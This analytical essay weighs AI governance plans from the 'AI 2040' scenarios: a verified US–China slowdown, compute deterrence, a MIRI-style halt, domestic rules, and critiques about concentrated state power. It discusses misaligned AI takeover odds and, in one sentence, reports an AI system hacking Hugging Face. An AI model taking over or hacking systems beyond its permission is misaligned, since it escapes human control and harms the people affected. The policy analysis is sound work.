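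Inspectors can discover violations, but the deal also needs a way to stop them. The proposed solution is mutually assured compute destruction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but threatens machines instead of people. Each country would build its new data centres in a third country where its rival could easily attack them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. American data centres in Texas wouldn't work, because China would have to attack the United States itself to reach them.

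In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, researcher Tom Davidson adds that, under the arrangement, each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Either country could then shut down the other's chips without a military strike, unless the other had secretly disabled the mechanism.

The "dry tinder" in Davidson's title is the compute that piles up during the slowdown. Plan A holds back software but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and by another factor of a hundred by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion could take a day.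 Whoever broke the deal could also use all the algorithms that the Consortium had published but banned.

A day is probably too short an estimate for the takeoff, because extra chips don't remove the delays from training runs. But even a two-month takeoff would be much worse than the year-long one that Plan A is supposed to prevent. Governments would also have more projects to watch, because the plan helps companies around the world catch up.

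Davidson's biggest doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. With data centres, the same fear of retaliation would protect the country that cheats. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return, so its leaders might prefer to keep them and join the race.

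China would have a further reason to hesitate. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in storage, where the threat can't reach them, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. Under the plan, China has a bit more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything outside storage, it would have only a tenth as much as the United States. Davidson adds that destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, since a cheater with robots and chip factories could soon rebuild them. The threat would also have to cover the robots and factories, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

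The threat therefore works only if leaders on both sides still believe, many years after signing, that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than losing most of their industry. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would keep leaders from hesitating, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy.

He would rather freeze the supply of chips first and let software improve slowly. He argues that a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous without the extra chips, and that it would be easier to change course later, because adding data centres is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests working out a version that mainly limits compute, and adds that it would be easier to enforce.

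They reply in the discussion below it that algorithms spread to secret projects and chips do not. This matters because, in the table above, faster progress in algorithms shortens a wait of 17 years to less than three. The spread of algorithms also weakens Davidson's argument about changing course. If governments let software improve first and later regretted it, the secret projects would already have the algorithms. Davidson proposes better security, and algorithms that work only on very large clusters, but he is unsure which approach is safer. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

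A separate critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan would fail by its authors' own standards and would destroy things the critic values. The second objection is part of the dispute over concentrated control. The critique also raises the question of how much structure the international rules should have. In a reply from the AI Futures Project, the author concedes that the plan is "relatively structureless" beyond transparency and the threat to compute, and that countries would have to settle disputes case by case. He or she thinks this is much better than no deal, and invites critics to propose a better structure.

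The gap could matter a lot in practice. Suppose an Indian company publishes training data meant to make its assistant more polite, and American researchers suspect that the data also makes the model smarter. Someone has to decide whether the company broke the rules. The possibility of bombing data centres doesn't help settle small cases like this, so a regime that makes hundreds of such decisions a year needs an accepted way of making them.

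### How Lifland compares the plans

The table below gives Lifland's estimates for each path, as reported by Hamamoto. They come from *Comparing Possible Plans*, Lifland's supplement to AI 2040. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control that humans cannot take back. Takeoff here is the period from the automated coder to AI that could take over. Plan C+ is a variant in which the government uses domestic regulation to slow development by at least two months, without sabotaging China.

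| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, spending the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D, the race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

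The first three columns of figures are Lifland's medians, which assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column is the range across five authors. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, so a difference such as 40 versus 45 percent means very little. He is confident, though, that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

Lifland estimates a 28 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over even under Plan A, though he expects the plan to give safety research 200,000 times as much compute and 5,000 times as many researcher-years as the race would. He evidently thinks that alignment could remain unsolved despite an enormous effort, or that governments could make serious mistakes in carrying out the plan.

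His co-authors disagree about how much safety the deal would add. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover in a race at 90 percent, and Greenblatt puts it at 45 percent. In the scenario's version of Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk at only about 20 percent. The authors' estimates for Plan A range from 19 to 30 percent. These figures rest on somewhat different assumptions, but they suggest that Kokotajlo would expect a treaty to reduce the risk greatly, while Greenblatt would expect little gain if the leading company used its lead well.

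Domestic regulation looks better once one considers how achievable each plan is. On Lifland's figures, moving from the race to Plan A adds 47 percentage points to the chance of avoiding takeover, while moving to domestic regulation adds 20. Campaigning for domestic regulation therefore makes more sense only if it is more than about twice as achievable as Plan A. The authors' odds suggest it may be close to that threshold.

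In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative domestic options for a slowdown. The government could pause improvements to the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. It could require companies to devote perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and 25 percent to safety work that outsiders can see. It could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It could also have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use around half their compute for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to roughly 10 percent.

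The project argues that these rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer leaked algorithms to copy. If so, a country that adopted such rules alone would lose less of its lead than it would if its rivals kept their pace.

### Stopping altogether

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks governments should halt the development of more capable AI. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a careful schedule for reaching superintelligence would help little until someone finds a different method.

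MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows what a halt could involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations in a training run, track chips and check how their owners use them. It would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. Many of the inspections would resemble Plan A's, but governments would not resume training more capable models after a short pause.

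The best argument for a halt is its simplicity. Regulators can enforce a ban on larger training runs without understanding much about AI. Under Plan A, they would have to judge repeatedly, across dozens of companies, whether a system approaching top human ability was safe to build, and one bad decision could cause a catastrophe. Supporters of a halt also doubt that such systems would help much with alignment, since they don't expect AI to become good at the hardest parts of that research before it becomes dangerous.

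AI 2040 treats this idea sympathetically and says a halt might be better than its own plan. It rejects a halt mainly on the expectation that the deal would break down. Lifland puts the chance that an international slowdown will dissolve or be badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent. If Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would at least have had help from better AI during that time, which a three-year halt would not have given them.

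A halt could also let a secret project take the lead, because the public systems would stop improving while the secret project slowly caught up. Under Plan A the public systems keep improving, so a secret project with few chips stays behind them. Supporters of a halt can answer that Plan A creates the dry tinder Davidson fears. A halt could also include dismantling the chip factories, which would make a renewed race much slower to start.

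The choice depends heavily on how long a deal would last. Lifland says that if the risk of the deal collapsing were very low, he would consider the two plans about equally good, and the halt possibly better. Even then, he would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would still be threats.

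## The case that societies restrain AI better than the scenarios assume

Plan A, the domestic rules and MIRI's halt all depend on governments deciding to slow AI down. Some critics expect much of the restraint to come without any such decision, as politicians, customers and courts each adjust to AI separately. If they are right, these adjustments will hinder the race in Plan D long before it produces superintelligence.

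### Trouble at home

Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, expects AI to disrupt politics inside both the United States and China well before it becomes superintelligent. Leaders in both countries would then have their own reasons to be careful.

He expects the conflict in the United States to be between the parties. Republicans complain of a decade of censorship on social media and fear the same from AI. Democrats worry about the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. More capable AI makes both fears worse, especially if each party comes to see certain AI companies as belonging to the other side. Senators can want limits on AI that their opponents control without having an opinion about superintelligence.

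In China the conflict would be between the Communist Party and the population. AI could help the party with surveillance and censorship, but it could also give ordinary people new ways to express discontent. Ngo thinks China's leaders care more about stability than American leaders do and plan further ahead, so they would probably prefer to go slowly.

He sees no strong reason why fear of a foreign rival should outweigh these worries. Even at the height of the Cold War, Americans fought one another over civil rights and Vietnam, and a united country could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union. The United States competed hardest in space, which required little change from most citizens.

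This history is less reassuring than Ngo suggests. Vietnam is an awkward example, because the United States fought there as part of the Cold War and during the same years built up a stockpile of more than 30,000 nuclear warheads. Domestic conflict may have kept Americans from reorganising their whole society around the Cold War, but it didn't stop a limited number of laboratories and factories from racing. AI research is also the work of a few companies, so Ngo's argument applies better to things that need broad consent, such as new power plants and the automation of millions of jobs.

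He has better evidence from the present. Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right both worry about what AI will do to Americans, while most warnings about Chinese AI come from Silicon Valley, including companies that want a reason to keep building. AI 2040 partly agrees with him, since AI is the deciding issue in its 2028 presidential election, but it still treats a race as the most likely result.

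### How talk of a race can help to cause one

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, objects to the race metaphor because it assumes that being ahead means winning. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that assumption. In the example, reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to a country, and losing control of it is worth 0 to everyone. If either of two countries rushes, there is a 30 percent chance that both lose control. If only one rushes, it comes first. If both rush or neither does, each has an even chance of coming first. The table gives one country's average result.

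| Its choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, if second place is worth 80 | 90 | 56 |
| Rush, if second place is worth 80 | 70 | 63 |
| Careful, if second place is worth 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Rush, if second place is worth 0 | 70 | 35 |

If second place is worth nothing, a country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, but if second place is worth 80, it should rush only when it expects its rival to rush. In the second case, leaders who could both have been careful may race because each has heard that the other is racing.

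Ngo thinks AI safety advocates have helped spread this belief, for example by supporting export controls against China. He compares them to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory. Von Neumann's wife and daughter both believed he favoured a preemptive war against the Soviet Union. In Ngo's account, von Neumann reasoned from abstract incentives and overlooked the many practical obstacles that kept the superpowers from attacking each other. Such advice also made war more likely, since a Soviet leader who took it seriously had more reason to strike first. Ngo thinks intellectuals are more prone to this mistake than ordinary citizens, who reason from concrete cases.

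The comparison fits Plan B, sabotaging China, much better than it fits a proposal for a treaty. Also, leaders' hesitation kept the nuclear peace because someone has to order an attack, but it won't stop an AI race, because companies are already building AI and will carry on.

Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he too has always hated the race framing. But he and Larsen both answer that people in Washington already think in these terms and would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the United States and China. He agrees with Ngo that the United States isn't running a planned national race. It lets its companies go at full speed, tries to deny China chips, and rejects many safeguards on the ground that they would let China win.

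Ngo says it is an open question whether the two countries will avoid a disastrous race. He would build any treaty on existing domestic regulation because he thinks that would make the treaty sturdier.

### Trial and error by many institutions

Krier trusts societies to muddle through by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If three American states adopt different rules for AI in hiring, employers and courts can compare the results after two years, which they couldn't do under a single national rule, and other states can copy the best rules. He makes an exception for a narrow set of dangers, such as engineered diseases, that justify acting in advance.

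He also argues that much of what Plan A proposes is already under way. Companies, academics and nonprofits are working on outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. This work began without a treaty, and Krier recalls that people once thought none of it would happen. He adds that people learn about AI by developing it, and that a pause at GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, would have left them far worse off. Tabarrok similarly asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, a much later Anthropic model, safe.

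In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project welcomes the existence of many of the pieces. It also points out that Plan A wouldn't have stopped AI development at GPT-2, because its pause comes much later. But the existing pieces are weaker than Krier's list suggests. An auditor who finds a problem may not be able to publish it, as Cotra discovered at METR, and usually can't make the company stop.

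The group's main reply is that trial and error takes time. It expects that under the rival plans, companies would have "a few months at most" to test alignment methods before they must hand work over to their AIs. Plan A would add ten years. Even then, one of the scenario's authors says in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, countries would mostly "just have to muddle through".

The two sides mean different things by trial and error. Krier wants many institutions to try different rules. Plan A gives companies longer to experiment, but under one capability limit set by two governments. If that limit is wrong, no member country can try another. A commenter on the group's reply also noted that forcing companies to publish their research is a very large change to start with. But Krier's method works only if people survive their errors and can correct them. He accepts this for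 engineered diseases, so he needs a reason to treat advanced AI differently.

He gives one in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay he wrote before Plan A appeared. He expects AI to speed up the development of models but thinks the economy will absorb them much more slowly. When AI automates 95 percent of a process, the remaining 5 percent still takes human time. Even if the automated part took no time, the whole process would be only 20 times as fast.

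In AI 2040's racing branch, research reaches ten thousand times today's speed. That would require the part that still takes human time to shrink to 0.01 percent of the original process. Krier's point is a good reason to doubt the figure, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because even at 20 times today's speed, researchers would do two decades of today's work in a year.

AI might also find ways around the slow parts. Krier's example is the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which invented much cheaper alternatives to Western methods. Even so, it needed years to deal with regulators and adapt its institutions.

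The need for revenue also restrains AI companies, which have to sell their current models to pay for developing new ones. Krier quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he couldn't buy a trillion dollars' worth of compute for 2027 because being wrong about growth by a single year would bankrupt the company. When courts or cautious customers delay sales, they therefore delay research. These delays would matter a great deal in a takeoff lasting several years, but a company that already owned its chips might finish a one-year takeoff before it ran out of money.

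Krier assumes throughout that AI systems will keep following instructions, and says there will be no runaway as long as they do. The AI Futures Project doesn't accept this assumption. Mowshowitz calls muddling through "a really dumb strategy", and says that even people who intend to muddle through should work out their next options.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives the fullest account of how ordinary institutions might keep people in control of AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word misled some readers and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better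 title.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they deny that capability alone gives it power, because people decide what to let it do. In one of their examples, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down at once, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. Firms trust a system with large tasks only after it has done well at small ones.

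Regulators and courts add to this pressure. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Safety problems also contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedy to work for AI, one industry at a time. They admit it has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused which harm.

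Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, because a government that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mostly harms its own citizens. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, which a public backlash held back in many countries. Their argument covers accidents in civilian use and leaves out military AI, which is a large omission in any argument about the United States and China.

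Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect whistleblowers and help hospitals find security flaws in their software. These measures would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. They also favour open models, but they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

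Their latest statement is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson accepts that AI has changed the economy slowly so far, but he thinks its dangers can surprise even its developers and may justify extraordinary government action.

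Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before harm occurs, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that restricting access to powerful models would gain at most a few months, because competitors catch up fast, and that governments would then need ever harsher rules to keep the restrictions working. Kapoor and Narayanan would use those months to strengthen defences.

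In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede two points that weaken the case for relying on dispersed adjustment. The first is that criminals can adopt AI without waiting for slow organisations. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. In the early years of the internet, defenders fell behind for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

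The other admission concerns the American government. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". The May 2026 essay is less optimistic. It blames decades of accumulated veto points and procedures for weakening the government, and finds no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and transparency. Resilience needs Congress, agencies, states and hospitals to do their separate jobs well, so Kapoor and Narayanan are recommending the kind of work they think Washington does badly. They answer that the government should improve, because the alternative is more drastic and less effective action later.

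Kokotajlo replies that companies are already using AI to speed up their own AI research, which he thinks is probably AI's most important real-world effect. The checks Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly come later, between a finished product and the public. They respond that danger comes mainly from deployment, so faster research matters less. But OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face without any customer having to trust it first.

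### Could the law keep up with a takeoff?

The AI Futures Project agrees that wider use of AI helps society react, provided AI doesn't improve faster than people can respond. On AI 2040's default path, people have about a year to respond, from early 2030 to early 2031. The table compares four recent laws with that one-year period.

| Law | First step | Powers or duties begin | Time taken | End date if begun in January 2030 |
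|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | spring 2035 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | November 2031 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | around the end of 2030 |
| US pandemic relief (CARES Act) | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days | January 2030 |

If work began at the start of the takeoff, a law like the EU's would arrive four years after superintelligence. One like New York's would be late by most of a year, and one like California's would take effect just before superintelligence. California's figure also makes the process look faster than it was, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor regard that bill as an example of overly aggressive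 safety law.

But legislators can act before a takeoff. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The enforcement powers now exist, more than three years before the takeoff in AI 2040 begins. A regulator that already has the power to act can also move quickly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

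The existing AI laws give regulators much less control than that. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The European Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but the EU's AI Act largely exempts research done before a model goes on sale. Neither law lets a regulator halt a takeoff inside an American laboratory, but they could help someone notice one, and a government might then take emergency action.

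The pandemic shows how fast governments can act. Congress passed the $2 trillion relief act about two months after the first confirmed American case, and state governors closed businesses within days of deciding to. Mowshowitz uses Covid to argue that policies that look impossible in January can be in force by spring. He also thinks more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, even though most people dismissed the danger then.

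Governments would find it harder to respond to an AI takeoff than to Covid. Covid filled hospitals, whereas a company's AI research could speed up without outsiders noticing. The Covid relief act gave people money and passed the Senate 96 to 0, but halting the work of some of the country's most valuable companies would set off lawsuits and intense lobbying. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a president couldn't simply impose Plan A, because power is split among Congress, the courts, agencies, states and private owners. An emergency halt would meet the same obstacles, and the companies could continue their research without a vote in Congress.

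Relying on emergency orders also means giving up much of the normal-technology position, because such orders closely match Kapoor and Narayanan's description of extraordinary intervention. Governors closed businesses by decree before most of the harm had occurred, and the burden fell on shopkeepers who hadn't caused it.

The comparison is a reason not to wait for a crisis before writing ordinary laws, but only if takeoff is as fast as AI 2040 assumes. If takeoff took three years, laws like California's and New York's could take effect in time even if legislators started late. Ngo expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will be about as important as control over the American or Chinese military is today. On that schedule, even laws made at the EU's pace might take effect in time.

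Even Plan A would give institutions a lot to absorb. Its ten extra years are enough to pass about two laws at the EU's pace. But Rodriguez and Cox, introducing Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, say that only 8 percent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Courts, schools and welfare offices would have to adapt faster than they ever have. Ngo doubts that anyone wants the "five centuries in five years" of progress that the scenario describes. People who value trial and error as a way to correct mistakes have reason to want a slower plan.

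## The case that the slowdown would concentrate control

Some critics of Plan A object less to its pace than to who would be in charge. The plan needs monitored data centres, a limit on AI capabilities, and permits for new chips and robots. Only governments could run all this. Governments have committed most of the worst abuses of modern times, and they tend to find new uses for the powers they hold. The critics conclude that a state with the power to stop a dangerous training run would eventually use that power against its opponents.

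Governments do use powers granted for one purpose to serve others. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and presidents have since used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula and to make AI companies report on their training runs. Those uses were mild, but the use of the 1940 census did serious harm. Americans answered it under a promise of confidentiality, and the Census Bureau then gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, which helped the army round them up in 1942.

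Krier's claim that the machinery of the state enabled past horrors "more often than not" is hard to dispute, but companies have done comparable harm when they governed. The East India Company, for example, ruled much of India with its own taxes and army.

### Inspectors who look for cheating

Krier argues this most sharply in his nine objections to Plan A, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reprints. He writes that the inspections would detect a country that defects from the plan but would do little to prevent abuse by the people running the plan. He worries about the power to shut down 90 percent of training compute and about network taps, which would let inspectors see the data passing through a data centre. In his view, the AI Futures Project thinks of concentrating power as something companies do, and its remedy only changes who holds the power.

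Mutually assured compute destruction punishes racing, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds no comparable mechanism in the plan to make either government respect its own citizens' privacy. If the FBI used the taps to read what American journalists ask their AI systems, Chinese inspectors would have no reason to complain, because the United States would still be keeping its side of the deal. American inspectors would have as little reason to stop China's security ministry from doing the same to Chinese lawyers.

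*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways that advanced AI could ruin a free society. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone, or private groups with powerful AI could leave the state too weak to govern. Krier therefore isn't hostile to government as such, but on this view Plan A guards against companies becoming too powerful by giving governments tools they could use to become despotic.

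*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Naam's objection that the proposals violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. The free speech objection fits Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A federal court treated computer code as speech in a 1996 case about encryption, but whether a model's weights would count is unsettled. The objection about searches fits the taps, which pick up everyone's data whether or not anyone suspects them, while police normally need a warrant that names the place they want to search.

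Mowshowitz answers that the United States already violates the same amendments far more and is still a largely free country. His examples include the income tax, the war on drugs and the response to Covid. They show that a country can stay free despite intrusive laws, but not whether it could stay free under this one. Tax officials learn what a person earns, while someone with access to a tap could learn what the person asks, plans and writes.

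### How much would governments see?

Alexander thinks it is wrong to describe the rules as a surveillance state. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares them to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and admit inspectors, and each sale to a patient goes into a database. The system annoys doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and most other people never notice the rules. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness of regulation.

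He adds that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because the rules mainly cover specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production grew enough for someone to gather that many unnoticed, governments might tax the devices until manufacturers redesigned the chips.

The comparison with medicines is a good answer to people who object to registering chips. It doesn't support recording what people do with the chips, because a pharmacist's database doesn't include what the patient told her doctor.

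*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on that problem. Plan A would run nearly all AI in data centres where governments have physical access to the unencrypted traffic. In the scenario, businesses take advice from AI, engineers design products with it, and politicians use it to plan their campaigns, so a government that could read the traffic could read almost all of this work.

The main protection is zero data retention, under which a company keeps no record of what a customer asks. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the Plan A scenario, allows complete zero retention only for low-risk uses of AIs that are behind the frontier. Companies would have to log what AIs do in dangerous fields, such as making robots or researching engineered pandemics.

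According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run with complete zero retention. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version, in which companies presumably keep a random sample. The world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, so complete zero retention would cover at most 0.05 percent of them and the probabilistic version about half. If the stock of chips grew a hundredfold and the caps didn't change, those shares would fall to 0.0005 percent and half a percent. Older models need less compute for each answer, so complete zero retention could reach more people than one would expect from these percentages.

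Alexander counts zero retention in Plan A's favour, because companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Alexander is right that people have little privacy now, but Plan A would guarantee more of it for only a small part of AI use, and a government could withdraw the guarantee without giving its rival any reason to retaliate.

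The ban on open-weight models removes another protection, because a small company can use such a model to offer private AI on its own servers. In the discussion that followed it, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compared this with strong encryption, which doesn't mark its users as suspects if enough people use it, even though most don't. Defenders of Plan A reply that open-weight models may disappear anyway. Alexander says the latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion.

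In that discussion, one of the scenario's authors concedes that Plan A would still work fairly well without the ban and with much more zero retention. If so, the AI Futures Project should probably make both changes, since they would remove two of the best arguments against the plan.

### Do the existing powers of government answer the objection?

The AI Futures Project replies that governments can already do much of what its critics fear. A president could take control of an AI company through the Defense Production Act or destroy its revenue with export controls, and the government can look inside data centres. Scott Alexander adds on Astral Codex Ten that Washington recently imposed a temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers.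 He had not heard of the chip rules before, and he knows of no critic of Plan A who objected to them.

This shows that the government would still have some power over AI if Plan A were rejected. But its current powers take effort to use. A reader of the exchange with Krier pointed out that a president who tried to seize a company would spend a lot of political capital and might lose in court, as Harry Truman did after he seized steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. The American government also has to give a reason when it makes a company hand over recorded conversations. With a tap in place, officials could listen without making a request that a judge could refuse.

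The group also argues that publication would let outsiders check the regulators. Anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban on a training method, so officials would find it harder to ban one on a pretext. *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that under current secrecy, the only experts with the latest information would be employees of the companies officials are trying to regulate. With publication, officials would no longer depend on those employees, and courts would have evidence to review.

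Total research transparency would do much less about surveillance, because it doesn't extend to people's use of AI and so wouldn't reveal what a security service does with a tap. Krier also doubts the scenario's claim that the Chinese public would get to see what its regulators do.

The final deal may not include publication either. The AI Futures Project lists preventing abuse as its second most important reason for total research transparency. Yet a co-author tells a reader that this transparency isn't "load bearing" and that Plan A could go ahead with a weaker version. Cotra likes the idea but expects governments to settle for less. A deal without total transparency would keep the taps and compute limits but lose much of the protection against their abuse.

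A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more generally that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they have every reason to prefer it. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never make companies publish their algorithms.

The AI Futures Project replies that its rivals' plans have the same weakness, and that control by several governments would be much better than control by one dictator. This is a fair defence of Plan A against the race, but it does not remove the weakness. Better equipment might reduce it. For example, the shared testing facility described in *Verification for International AI Governance* could replace some of the taps.

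The group has a stronger case that more companies and countries would reach the frontier. Alexander cites the group's prediction that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. No single company or government could then easily dominate the rest. Companies with similar models might also compete by offering better privacy.

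But this helps a citizen less when her own government has become abusive. Every company in the country answers to the same regulator, and she can't simply switch to a foreign company if foreign companies block her at that government's request. Alexander observes that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users.

The tone of the exchange with Krier reflected badly on the AI Futures Project. Its response opens with a list of "False Representations", and some entries do identify misrepresentations. For example, Krier quoted the line that no central planner can regulate AI worldwide as though the group regretted this, when it was describing a constraint on its plan. Other entries are disagreements, such as whether the plan amounts to "de facto" nationalisation, as Krier thinks. The group replies that the companies would remain private, but a person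 could know that and still agree with Krier.

Several readers complained about this. One couldn't tell which quotations were supposed to be misleading and which merely wrong. Another found the response too angry and thought better of Krier after reading it. The author who answered maintained that all the quotations were misleading to some degree, but conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which the author called "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to use that role badly. The response would have been more persuasive if it had opened with that concession.

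### A deal from above and a handover without a vote

Ngo thinks governments could easily use a treaty imposed from the top to consolidate power at home. American presidents lead on foreign policy, so a president who had negotiated Plan A could present each new power over AI companies as an obligation to China and treat domestic critics as a danger to the peace. If Congress had passed rules first, the treaty would extend limits that legislators had already debated.

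Alexander says that Plan A is meant to have Congress share control with the president. But America makes only good choices in *Introducing Plan A*, so the scenario can't show how a president who makes bad ones would use the new powers, which is the case Ngo and Krier have in mind.

The handover at the end raises a separate problem of consent. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over authority in 2040. Ngo argues that even if experts were confident by then, most people couldn't understand and agree to the change so quickly. Americans would elect a new Congress in November 2038, but the presidential election of November 2040 might come after the handover. Chinese citizens would have no competitive national election. Ngo adds that a coordinated handover seems to require international regulators, whereas he would let each country's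 citizens decide how much influence AI should have there.

Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. That reduces the danger of trusting AI too early, but it doesn't give the public a say, because experts would decide whether alignment had been solved. Consent also matters more here than in ordinary politics, because nobody could reverse the handover, whereas voters can remove a government they regret at the next election.

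Governments could hold a vote before the AIs were ready, such as in 2033. But voters then would know little about the AIs of 2040, so they could reasonably approve the principle and insist on a second vote. A second vote would take time, and the longer governments wait, the more likely the deal is to collapse.

### Why a race might concentrate control more

A person can accept most of these objections and still prefer Plan A, because the race might put power in even fewer hands. Power is fairly spread out today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company whose AI could do most people's jobs might earn far more.

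Alexander compares such a company to Google in search, except that its market would be all the world's labour. Its government would eventually take an interest. Officials and executives might merge into one ruling group, the government might seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government and become something like the East India Company.

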